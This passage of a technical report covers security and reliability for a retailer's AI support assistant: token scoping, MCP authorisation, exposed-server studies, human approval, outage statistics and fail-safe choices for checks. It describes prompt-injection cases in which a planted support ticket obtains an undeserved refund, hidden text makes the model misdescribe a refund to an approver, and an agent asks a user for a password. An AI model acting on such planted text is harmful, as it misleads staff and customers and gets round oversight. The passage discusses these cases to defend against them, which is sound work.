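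Traditional access tokens often carry only a broad permission such as "read orders". NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of the OAuth standard for access tokens, as a way to make permissions more specific. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, which aim to keep the user's identity and narrow the permissions as one service or agent calls another. A refund system should also have its own token, so that a token for reading orders doesn't work there.

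Besides giving tokens a short expiry, the retailer can tie them to a secret key that the agent holds, as NIST suggests, so that a thief would need both the token and the key. Cancelling a token before it expires is harder, because a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting it. For reading orders, a ten-minute delay before the token stops working may be acceptable. For refunds, the service can check with the authorisation server, which issues the tokens, that each one is still valid. If the assistant misbehaves, the retailer can cancel the assistant's own identity and stop all its conversations without locking customers out of their accounts.

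These limits don't make the assistant's decisions correct. A customer could still write a support ticket with malicious instructions that get her an undeserved €50 refund on her own order, because her permissions, the assistant's and the task's all allow refunds. The refund system therefore needs its own rules, such as one refund per order and a monthly limit per customer.

Coding tools are harder to restrict because they often run under an engineer's own account and can access everything the engineer can. NIST suggests a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where the agent can run code but has little access to anything outside it.

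An attacker who hijacks an internal tool can use whatever access its owner gave it, so the retailer should set each tool's permissions assuming that an outsider may one day control it.

### Authorisation in MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches a ticket system, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's software that calls them. The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026.

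Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* still makes authorisation optional in that version. If a server reached over the web uses authorisation, it "should" follow the protocol's rules. A server that runs as a local program on the user's machine should instead take its credentials from that machine.

The rules use OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for letting a program use someone's account without knowing the password. When an engineer connects a coding tool to a ticket server, the process is:

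1. The coding tool calls the ticket server without a token. The server refuses and says where to find its authorisation server, and may list the permissions needed.
2. The tool records the name of that authorisation server, known as the issuer. It also makes up a random secret and calculates the secret's hash.
3. It opens the login page in the engineer's browser and sends along the hash and the ticket server's address.
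4. The engineer logs in and approves. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the tool with a one-time code and, preferably, its issuer name.
5. The tool compares the issuer name with the one it recorded. If they match, it exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token.
6. The tool sends the token with every request, and the ticket server checks that the token was issued for it.

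This use of a secret and its hash is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). If a thief intercepts the one-time code, the authorisation server won't accept it without the secret, which the thief can't work out from the hash.

The check in step 6 binds the token to one server, so a malicious calendar server that receives an engineer's token can't use it on the ticket server. MCP servers also must not pass a client's token to other services, so a ticket server needs a separate credential for its database.

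The issuer check prevents a mix-up attack. An agent may deal with many authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one could trick the client into sending that server a code issued by another. Under the July revision, clients must compare the issuer name whenever the response includes one. If an authorisation server neither sends its name nor advertises that it will, the client may proceed without the check. The protocol's developers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

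An authorisation server must also identify the program requesting access. With dynamic registration, a program can register itself on the spot, choosing its own name and the address where the server will send codes. If the server's checks are weak, an attacker could register under a familiar name, give their own address, and lure an engineer into approving the request.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes the replacement, a client metadata document, which is a page that the program's developer publishes. The page's address is the program's identifier. The authorisation server fetches the page, checks that the identifier on it exactly matches the address, and sends codes only to return addresses listed there. An attacker can't edit the page on the real developer's site, but he can publish one with the same program name on his own site. The retailer should therefore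 accept only domains on an approved list, a check that the protocol makes optional.

The retailer's own assistant needs neither method, because the retailer can register it with the order service in advance. Dynamic registration is still a fallback for older authorisation servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a feature must stay deprecated for at least twelve months before removal, so dynamic registration should stay available until at least July 2027.

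Most of this was in place before July. The November 2025 revision of the protocol required OAuth 2.1 and recommended client metadata documents (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the newer changes as refinements of established practice. Suppliers that advertise support for the July version may therefore have changed little about their security, and those that support an older version may already have most of these protections.

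Under the new rules, web requests that call a tool must name it in a header, so a deployer's gateway can block the refund tool without reading the whole message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers must reject requests whose header and content don't match, which stops an attacker from labelling a refund as an order search.

An agent's permissions can also grow as it works. When it lacks a permission it needs, the server can refuse the request and name the missing permission. The client should then request a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new one. This saves repeated logins, but an agent that works all day could end up with every permission it has ever needed. The retailer should start each task with a fresh token.

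Following all these rules wouldn't stop the poisoned ticket, because they establish only which client and user are calling and what kinds of action the token allows. The order service also has to check whose order it is.

### How many servers check who is calling

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 MCP servers on the internet that responded correctly. Of these, 40.6% had no authentication, 29.0% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.5% used OAuth.

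The first figure probably overstates the risk, because most of the open servers that the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* explains that this can happen because some MCP servers require no login from callers but use stored credentials to reach the system behind them, so a stranger gets the same access as the server.

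Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers, but the researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration, so this share doesn't apply to MCP servers in general. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be better protected. The flaws varied in severity, and the researchers did not carry out attacks that would have exposed real users' data. The study predates the July revision, so the shares may have changed.

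In a separate scan, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 services reachable from the internet on 28 April 2026. Their tool names suggest that 1,056 offered direct database access, 43 managed customer contacts and 27 handled tickets. About 90 had tools with names like "run_command". Censys read the tool lists but didn't run the tools, so it can't tell how many would have worked. At least one alarming server was probably a decoy.

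The retailer can run the same kind of test on its own servers in a few minutes. An engineer requests the list of tools from each MCP server, using a machine outside the company network and sending no token. If a server returns its list, the retailer needs a good reason to keep that server public.

### Managing staff access centrally

In the ordinary MCP process, employees approve each of their own connections. An employee who uses ten tools has to approve ten connections, and the retailer has to cancel all ten when that person leaves.

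Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which staff log in to everything else. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June 2026 that it was stable. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how it works:

1. The employee logs in to the agent's software with her company account, and the software keeps proof of the login.
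2. When she needs the ticket server, the software sends that proof to the identity provider and asks for access.
3. The identity provider checks the company's rules, such as which team she is in. If they allow it, it issues a signed statement for the ticket server.
4. The software exchanges the statement for an access token at the ticket server's authorisation server.

She never sees an approval page for the ticket server. If the rules don't allow access, the software never gets a token.

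According to the protocol's documentation, cancelling someone's access takes effect immediately. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* says more cautiously that administrators can shorten token lifetimes so that access expires quickly, which implies that tokens already issued keep working until they expire. If an employee's software fetched a one-hour token at 9:00 and she lost access at 9:05, the token could still work at 9:55. The retailer should ask suppliers which description applies to their products.

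When Anthropic launched its version, the feature was in beta, worked with one identity provider, Okta, and connected to seven companies' tools. One of those companies, Atlassian, describes its own support as a private beta.

This convenience also increases risk, because an employee's agent can start its first session connected to everything her team may use, including tools she would never have connected herself. An attacker who hides text in one document can then misuse more tools through the agent. The retailer should give each team a short list of connections and require a separate request for any tool that sends messages or changes records. The extension covers only people with company accounts, so the assistant still needs the customer's login from the website.

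### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper proposes a project that would build example systems with commercial products and explain how to copy them. The standards it lists include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs identities that other programs can verify.

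The paper consists mostly of questions, such as how to limit an agent's rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need, how to link its actions to a person's approval, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The project would start with agents inside a company and might cover public-facing ones later. For the retailer, staff tools fit the first stage better than the support assistant does.

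The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. This NIST post lists recurring bad habits: shared passwords, permanent keys, overly broad access, agents running under personal accounts, and too much reliance on human approval. Galluzzo argues that established standards already provide much of what agents need. Respondents to a separate NIST request for information had similar views. They widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that existing security practices remain relevant but need adapting, according to Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security*.

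The project has not yet produced a practice guide. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, which uses "SI" (for "Super Intelligence") where the paper used "AI", lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has released a summary of the responses and now takes comments on a rolling basis, but it has yet to publish a draft project description. Galluzzo's November 2026 conference session still described the project as planned. The retailer shouldn't wait for the guide, since it can already use OAuth and short-lived tokens.

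### Asking a person first

The retailer can require a person to approve risky actions. For example, the assistant might propose refunds above €50 and let a member of staff decide whether to issue them. This works best when the mistake is visible on the screen, such as a €400 refund for a €60 lamp.

The refund system should build the approval screen from its own records. If the model writes the summary, hidden text in a ticket could make it describe a €400 refund as a routine correction. An approval should cover only the exact amount and account shown, so that the assistant can't change either afterwards.

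An MCP server can ask for confirmation during a tool call. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a server that asks whether to delete three files. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. Since July, servers can ask such questions only while handling a request from the client, which prevents unsolicited prompts. But the answer reaches the server through the agent's software, and the server can't verify whether a person clicked "yes" or the software filled it in. Staff should therefore approve large refunds on a separate page, using their own login.

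An agent that constantly asks for permission could also train its user to click "allow" without reading the request. NIST compares this to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password sends login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. This is an argument from analogy, and NIST gives no figures for how quickly people stop paying attention to agents' requests.

The effect on protection is easy to estimate for a given level of attention:

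share of bad requests caught = share that staff read properly × share that look wrong when read

Suppose one in 20 conversations leads to a refund and staff must approve every refund, which means 100 approvals a day. If staff read half of the requests properly, and 80% of the bad ones look wrong to a careful reader, they catch 40% of bad requests. If the retailer requires approval only for refunds above €50, and there are eight of those a day, staff might read nearly all of them and catch close to 80% of the bad ones. The smaller refunds then depend on the refund system's automatic limits.

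The retailer can measure how often staff catch bad requests by slipping 20 fake ones into the queue over a few months, with payment disabled, and counting how many they refuse. If they refuse 14, the measured catch rate is 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The result covers only the kinds of attack included in the test.

Approval offers weak protection against leaks, because few companies ask for confirmation each time an agent reads a record. It also creates an opening for attackers. NIST warns that an agent can use a request for input to ask for a user's password, which would let it act as that user. Staff need a rule that they never type a password into an agent's prompt.

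Users see fewer approval prompts if they approve a whole plan at the start, which NIST calls a "flight plan". The complaints handler could approve three steps: read this ticket, look up this order and draft a reply. If the assistant writes the plan before reading the ticket, and the software refuses any other step, text hidden in the ticket can't add a step that emails an outsider. It can still distort the draft, so she has to read the reply before sending it.

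## Setting reliability targets for models and security checks

The retailer needs numerical reliability targets for its models and security checks, because the support assistant is useful only while a model is responding, and permission checks and approval pages give no protection when they are down. It also has to decide in advance what happens when a model or check fails.

### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

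A service level indicator is a measurement of how well a service works, for example

availability = successful requests ÷ valid requests

A service level objective (SLO) is a target for that measurement over a period, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective allows:

error budget = (1 − objective) × period

Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so an objective of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure. When this error budget runs out, the retailer might postpone new features and work on repairs. If most of it is left, the retailer can attempt a risky upgrade.

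An outage that stays within the budget when measured in minutes can exceed it when measured in requests. With 2,000 conversations a day and three model calls in each, the retailer makes 180,000 calls in 30 days and is allowed 180 failures. Suppose the busiest hour brings a tenth of the day's calls, or 600. An outage of 43.2 minutes in that hour would cause 432 failures, more than twice the budget. Counting requests is closer to what customers experience, but a website that is completely down sends no requests and records no failures, so the retailer also needs to make test calls at regular intervals.

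Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a claim about reliability should state which users, conditions and version it covers, and how to decide whether a failure has occurred. The retailer could count a call as successful if the model returns a complete answer or a well-formed tool request within 20 seconds. A fluent answer with the wrong returns deadline would still pass, so staff also need to grade a random sample of conversations.

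Counting bugs is a poor way to measure reliability because some cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The retailer should start with whatever uses up most of its error budget.

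### How often hosted models are unavailable

Providers publish availability figures on their own status pages. The first figure below comes from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), and the rest come from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Each covers 90 days.

| Service | 90 days ending | Availability | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Late April 2026 | 99.05% | About 20 hours |
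| Claude API | 4 September 2026 | 99.5% | About 11 hours |
| claude.ai | 4 September 2026 | 99.4% | About 13 hours |
| ChatGPT | 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | About 8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | 4 September 2026 | 99.94% | About 1.3 hours |

The chatbots and the APIs have different figures, and the retailer should use the one for the API it calls. The Claude API's downtime roughly halved between the two periods, but this may not be a lasting improvement, because one bad day can change a 90-day figure a lot.

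Providers can also count the same outage differently. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, explain that OpenAI discounts outages that affect only some users:

counted outage = major outage + 0.3 × partial outage

Anthropic's API had 1,675 minutes of outage from July 2023 to August 2024, all of it partial. Applying OpenAI's discount for partial outages gives an availability of 99.92%, while counting every minute in full gives about 99.72%. A deployer whose calls all went to the affected part would have experienced availability closer to the lower figure.

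Status pages can also lag behind events. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists a 24-minute ChatGPT outage on 20 August 2026 that OpenAI acknowledged 39 minutes after user reports began, apparently after the outage had ended. The gateway should therefore switch models when its own calls fail, without waiting for an announcement.

An incident's length is an even worse guide to downtime. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) gives the duration as 164 hours and 37 minutes and lists the API among the affected services. The official incident was that a Claude add-in was missing from Microsoft Office for some users, and Anthropic said in its first update that core functionality was unaffected.

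This helps explain why a registry of incidents looks so much worse than the status pages. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, gathered reports about 17 model developers from January 2025 to October 2026 and counted 709 disruptions relevant to software developers that lasted between one and 24 hours. Anthropic had 303 of these (838 hours in total), OpenAI had 175 (887 hours), and Google had 37 (218 hours). Anthropic's 838 hours are about 5% of the period, roughly ten times the share of downtime on its status page in September. But the registry counts the full length of a disruption even if most requests succeeded, and it includes coding tools that the retailer's assistant doesn't use. A company that publishes fewer incidents will also look more reliable.

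User reports suggest that disruptions have become more common. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the analytics company Ookla counted days on which an AI app received more than ten times its median number of problem reports. Across four apps, the number of such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, so part of the rise probably comes from more people using it.

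The retailer's own gateway log is the best source for setting a target, because it covers the model, region and hours the retailer uses. The hours matter because incidents in the data from Chu and colleagues peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, which is 17:00 to 1:00 in most of western Europe, when many people shop online.

### Why models stop answering

Wu found that 95% of status reports from hosted-model providers gave no root cause. Among disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from an upstream cloud service, 20% from a deployment or configuration change, and 19% from too little capacity. These disruptions may not be typical, since a provider has more reason to name a cause when another company is at fault.

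*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a study from inside Microsoft, analysed all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on one of the company's platforms for running models. Engineers assigned each incident to one category, and agreed about 90% of the time when they classified a sample again.

| Category | Share of incidents | Most common problem |
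|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 60% | Requests timing out |
| Infrastructure | 20% | Faulty deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 16% | Missing or wrong request headers |
| Operations | 4% | Problems during a rollout |

Automatic monitoring detected 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, but not the other 41. In April, a quarter of incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate, and in May a quarter took longer than 49 hours. That is far too long for a shop to wait, even if the service wasn't completely down the whole time.

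About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address at which a customer reaches a particular model. Switching to another endpoint should therefore help in most cases. Microsoft's engineers used traffic redirection as the main fix in only seven incidents, and 75 needed no action beyond monitoring. Some of those 75 may have ended before anyone could act.

Some timeouts were avoidable. In one case, the front end timed out on long requests that the model eventually answered. After Microsoft changed how it kept connections open, one customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% to 0.47% in a month. This before-and-after comparison covers a single customer, but Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for others. The retailer can stream answers in pieces so that its software doesn't treat a slow answer as a dead connection.

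The study covers one company and only serious incidents. It also can't include failures that neither the monitoring nor a customer noticed.

### Failures that return a success code

A model call can go wrong even when the server returns status code 200, which means success. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five failures of gateways and the software around them, including two in which the call still returns 200.

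One gateway kept conversation histories in a shared store. With five conversations at once, almost every switch to the fallback model preserved the right history, but with 100, only about 28% did, because parallel requests overwrote the same data. The fallback model received fragments of other people's conversations, yet every response returned HTTP status 200 (success). At the retailer, this would be a privacy breach that its availability figures wouldn't show.

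The other silent failure damaged tool requests. A model issued two tool requests at once, and the gateway labelled both as number 0. The receiving program then joined them into one unusable request. An error appeared only on the next turn, so the developer suspected the network.

Pandey and Singh conclude that the most serious failures tend to be silent. Five hand-picked examples can't establish that, and the two they studied most closely came from a test designed to stress conversation histories. But monitoring based on codes and response times can't detect this kind of fault.

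The retailer can send a test conversation through the whole system every five minutes, with a known answer and a known tool request. That makes 288 tests a day. If a fault damages 1% of replies at random, the chance of catching it within a day is

1 − 0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 94%

Faults that appear only under load need a different test. The retailer can run 100 conversations at once in a test system, put a different code word in each, and check that no code word turns up in another conversation.

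### What the parts add up to

A customer gets an answer only if every necessary part of the system works. If the parts fail independently, the system's availability is the product of their availabilities.

| Part | Availability | Minutes lost in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 99.95% | 22 |
| Gateway | 99.99% | 4 |
| Document search | 99.9% | 43 |
| Hosted model | 99.05% | 410 |
| All four | 98.9% | 479 |

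The model accounts for most of the loss, so a fallback is the obvious remedy. Suppose each of two models is down for a share u of the time, and they share a fraction s of that downtime. Both are then down for about

s × u + ((1 − s) × u)²

With 99.05% availability, u is 0.0095. If the models fail independently, s is zero and both are down for 0.009% of the time. Their combined availability is 99.99%, or about four minutes of downtime in 30 days. If they share a fifth of their downtime, both are down for 0.196% of the time, and combined availability falls to 99.8%, or about 85 minutes of downtime. Almost all of that comes from the shared downtime, so a fallback that fails for different reasons helps more than one that rarely fails.

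The retailer still couldn't promise 99.9%. Even if the models never failed, the application, gateway and search would together lose 69 minutes a month, and 99.9% allows only 43. With two models that share a fifth of their downtime, the whole system loses about 154 minutes. An objective of 99.5% allows 216 minutes, which leaves 62 for switching between models.

Those 62 minutes could run out quickly. The 303 Anthropic disruptions in Wu's registry average about 14 a month. If all of them affected the retailer and the gateway took three minutes to notice each one and switch, customers would lose another 42 minutes a month. Many of the disruptions wouldn't affect the retailer, but the registry also leaves out disruptions shorter than an hour.

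The calculation also assumes that Deskhand is as reliable as the hosted model. The retailer can check this only by running Deskhand. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by people using open-weight DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models and found the same root causes in all three families. Replacing Deskhand with a Llama model would therefore probably not improve reliability much.

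### Whether providers fail together

Models from the same provider often fail together, so a second model from that provider is a poor fallback during an outage. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported elevated errors on all of its current Claude models. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) gives the duration as 1 hour and 18 minutes. In the older data from Chu and colleagues, when one of Anthropic's services had an outage, each of the others had more than an 80% chance of having one on the same day.

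The evidence is less clear on whether outages at different providers are correlated. Chu and colleagues report no correlation, but in their data ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when Claude did. ChatGPT had outages on about 11% of all days, so about three shared days would be expected by chance. Seven is a small number, though, and both companies' incidents cluster on weekdays, which would produce some overlap even without a common cause.

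Two providers can also fail on the same day but at different times. ChatGPT had trouble on 23 November too, but IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) puts the start at 15:50 UTC, more than four hours after Claude had recovered. A deployer using both could have switched to ChatGPT during Claude's outage and back to Claude when ChatGPT had trouble.

That wouldn't have worked on 3 September 2026. Notebookcheck reports that Anthropic had an incident from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC and OpenAI had one from 14:58 to 16:55, an overlap of 78 minutes. Grok also failed that day, while Google posted no outage notice for Gemini. The overlap equals about a sixth of ChatGPT's 467 minutes of downtime over the 90 days. The comparison is rough because incident length differs from counted downtime, but it suggests that assuming a fifth of downtime is shared is plausible.

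Nobody confirmed a cause for the September failures. Some coverage blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's incident history. ICTbusiness reports that earlier failures at Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025 and at Microsoft's nine days later spread to AI services. An outsider usually can't tell which clouds a provider relies on.

Deskhand has an advantage here because it runs on the retailer's machines. The retailer would lose much of that advantage if it rented those machines in the cloud region its provider uses. The two models also share the gateway and the application, so a fallback can't help if either fails.

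### Losing a model without an outage

Governments can make a model unavailable too. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available. The two models had launched only three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so few products can have depended on them yet.

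Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. The 19 days without it would use up the error budget of a 99.9% objective for more than 50 years. Anthropic's status page showed 99.5% uptime for the API over a 90-day period that included those 19 days. That figure is an average across models, so it can stay high while one model is completely unavailable.

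An older Claude model would have kept a product running through the June order but not through the November outage, which needed a different fallback. Using a rival US provider doesn't fully protect against government action. DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Nobody can switch off Deskhand's weights remotely, but a new law or a licence dispute could force the retailer to stop using them.

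Model retirement is more predictable. A provider eventually stops offering old models, and the retailer needs enough notice to test and approve a replacement. The retailer should get a notice period written into the contract and compare it with the replacement time listed in its inventory. If moving to another model takes three months, a 60-day notice period is too short.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The researchers asked each service for a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. They repeated this every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints from ten providers, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a method based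 on test questions.

The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and it can detect a change but not whether the answers got worse. A suspected change is still a good reason to repeat the acceptance test.

### What to test a fallback for

Besides passing its own acceptance test, the fallback has to take over in the middle of real conversations. A drill should cover these points:

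- **History.** *ContinuityBench* (2026) warns that common gateways redirect only the current request. If the provider stored the conversation, the fallback receives the latest message without the rest. The application can avoid this by sending the full conversation each time.
- **Length.** The system prompt, documents and conversation must fit within the amount of text that the fallback can read.
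- **Tools.** The fallback must write tool requests in a form that the application understands, including two requests at once. Deskhand has no access to refunds, so it must send those customers to staff and not promise them money.
- **Speed under full load.** A model server keeps intermediate results for each conversation in memory. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) points out that these can take up several gigabytes, which makes it costly to move a conversation. The fallback has to process every open conversation again from the beginning.
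- **Duration.** Between 6% and 8% of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents studied by Chu and colleagues lasted more than a day, so the fallback needs enough capacity for a whole day's traffic.

An organisation still needs these tests when it uses another host for the same open-weight model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts in late 2025 and found that models with the same name differed in speed, maximum text length, supported features and error handling. Some hosts returned wrong status codes or put an error message inside an apparently normal stream of text. A gateway that relies on status codes could miss such an error and never switch.

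Retries also need testing. When Pandey and Singh simulated a brief provider failure, 100 agents retried at the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries hit the provider's rate limit again, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Each agent should instead wait longer after every failure and add a random delay. The gateway should also stop sending requests for a while when most of them fail.

The retailer could run a one-hour drill every month at a quiet time, and one a year at a busy time. Its policy allows Deskhand only when the hosted model is down, so the governance service has to approve an exception for the drill. The retailer should also practise switching back to the hosted model, since a gateway that switches back too early will send customers to a model that is still failing.

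### Targets for the security checks

The incident studies described above give no targets for scanners or governance services. The numbers below are starting points based on the retailer's workload, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

| Measure | Starting target |
|---|---|
| Time from a model's arrival to its scan result | 95% within one hour |
| Age of the oldest file waiting for a scan | Under four hours |
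| Time since the last successful update of detection rules | Under 24 hours |
| Time to rescan stored models after an update | Under seven days |
| Time for the gateway to make a policy decision | 99% within 50 milliseconds |
| Time for a withdrawn approval to reach the gateway | Under five minutes |
| Harmful test files missed | None of 20 each month |
| Time spent reviewing false alerts | Under two hours a week |

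Scans can be slow because approving a model takes days anyway. A company whose engineers try new models every hour would want results within minutes, or the engineers may start to avoid the scanner.

The length of the queue means little without the rate at which files arrive. In a steady state,

files in the system = files arriving per hour × average hours each file spends there

A large company that receives 60 files an hour and takes half an hour to process each will normally have 30 files in the system, whereas 30 at the retailer would mean something is stuck. The age of the oldest file is easier to interpret than the number of files, and it also reveals when one file keeps crashing the scanner while the others pass. If 60 files arrive each hour and the scanner can handle only 50, the backlog grows by ten an hour until the company adds capacity.

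The age of the rules should count from the last successful update. Otherwise, an updater that tries every hour and always fails would look healthy. New rules also matter for files that have already been checked, because a model that passed in October may match a rule written in November.

The policy decision adds to every customer's waiting time. On Microsoft's platform, the median request took about 0.28 seconds from start to finish in June 2025, so a 50-millisecond check would have added almost a fifth to that time. The retailer's longer answers probably take several seconds, so customers wouldn't notice an extra 50 milliseconds.

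To check for missed files, the retailer can plant twenty harmless copies of known attacks and count how many the scanner flags. Twenty files are too few to measure the scanner's accuracy, but they will quickly show if it has stopped working.

Tightening one of the last two targets can make the other harder to meet. If false alerts take six hours a week, somebody will want to loosen the rules, and the planted files will show whether the looser rules still catch known attacks.

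An error budget suits a security check's availability but not its enforcement. If the gateway is available 99.9% of the time, a few customers have to try again. If it enforces its policy on 99.9% of calls, six of the retailer's 6,000 daily calls get through unchecked, and an attacker will look for a way to get their own calls through like this. The retailer should aim for zero unchecked calls and investigate any that occur.

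### Whether a failed check should block or allow

When a check stops working, the system can either block whatever the check would have screened or allow it through. Blocking is safer against attacks but turns a fault in the check into an outage. The retailer should choose separately for each check.

| Check that has failed | What the system should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and hash check on a model file | Block loading, but leave running servers alone | Someone who can replace the file may also be able to break the check |
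| Model scanner | Block new models | The approved ones still work, so waiting costs little |
| Caller's identity at the gateway | Block | Otherwise anyone who can reach the gateway can use the models |
| Governance service | Allow for 24 hours under the gateway's last signed policy, then block | Most rules don't change within a day |
| Spending counter | Allow up to a fixed number of calls per hour | This caps the loss without closing the assistant |
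| Prompt-injection filter | Allow answers and order look-ups, block refunds | Permissions still protect other customers' data |
| Permission check on orders and tickets | Block private records, allow the public returns policy | A wrong answer here exposes a stranger's address |
| Refund limits or staff approval | Hold the refund | A late refund is easier to put right than a stolen one |
| Request log | Allow while the gateway can store entries locally, then block refunds | Staff would have no record for investigating a disputed refund |

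A security check such as the spending counter can cause an outage. Pandey and Singh describe a gateway that counted the requests in progress for each API key. When a provider failed, the gateway sometimes didn't subtract the failed request. The count eventually reached its limit, and the gateway rejected every new request even though none was in progress. Giving each entry an expiry time prevents this. If the retailer's counter fails altogether, the gateway could allow up to 700 calls an hour, slightly above the 600 in the busiest hour. At a maximum of 8.8 cents a call, the retailer would risk about $62 an hour.

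A gateway using a stored copy of the policy doesn't receive changes while the governance service is down. If the service fails at noon and the security team needs to withdraw an application's access at one o'clock, the gateway will keep accepting that application's requests. The team therefore needs a way to block a caller directly at the gateway.

For less obvious cases, a rough comparison helps. The system should block if

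chance that an unchecked request is harmful × harm it would do > cost of refusing an honest request

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains an injection attempt, a successful attempt costs the retailer €100, and turning away an honest customer costs €2 in staff time. Answering without the filter then costs an average of at most one cent per conversation, far less than turning a customer away, so the assistant should keep answering while the filter is down.

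The result changes if the attacker caused the failure. A message that crashes the filter is much more likely than an ordinary message to be an attack. If the chance of an attack is one in ten, the left side rises to €10. The assistant should therefore keep working when the filter is down for everyone, but reject an individual message that the filter can't process. An attacker might also take the whole filter down on purpose, which is another reason to block refunds until it recovers.

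Failures of checks and models also tend to coincide. The two cost and rate-limit failures in *Failure Atlas* both began with trouble at a provider. During an outage, the retailer may have to load Deskhand on a server, and a broken signature check could then leave it with no model. The retailer can avoid this by keeping one verified copy of Deskhand running at all times, though this may cost a little more.

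Staff will sometimes need to override a block, for example when the scanner crashes on a harmless model that the retailer urgently needs. An override should require two people, cover one named file or caller, and expire within hours.

The retailer can test the table by stopping each check in a test system and observing the result. A programmer may have intended the scanner to block on failure but written code that treats an empty report as a clean one.

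## Patching, logging and responding to incidents

Models and security checks run on ordinary software, and a flaw in that software can expose keys and customer data even if the model is sound. The inference engine that runs Deskhand holds customers' conversations in memory while it answers them. A gateway library translates calls into each provider's format, so it handles those providers' keys. An agent framework runs the loop between the model and its tools, and often has the credentials for both.

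### Flaws in engines, gateways and package stores

Two flaws from 2025 affected vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. CVE-2025-32444 affected machines using an add-on called Mooncake, in versions from 0.6.5 until the fix in 0.8.5. These machines exchanged Pickle data over connections that required no login, so anyone who could reach one could run code on the server. CVE-2025-62164, fixed in version 0.11.1, was in how vLLM loaded embeddings (lists of numbers that stand in for text) sent by callers. vLLM didn't check them enough, so a malformed one could crash the server or possibly run code on it.

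The retailer's firewall would stop the first attack, because Deskhand's server accepts connections only from the gateway. It wouldn't stop the second if the gateway forwarded the embeddings. The gateway should therefore reject every type of request that the retailer's applications don't use.

Gateway software has a similar record. depscope's *litellm* lists earlier flaws in the LiteLLM library that allowed code execution, SQL injection and the leak of keys for a logging service. It rates all three as medium severity, but a company whose gateway holds every provider key should probably treat them as more serious than that.

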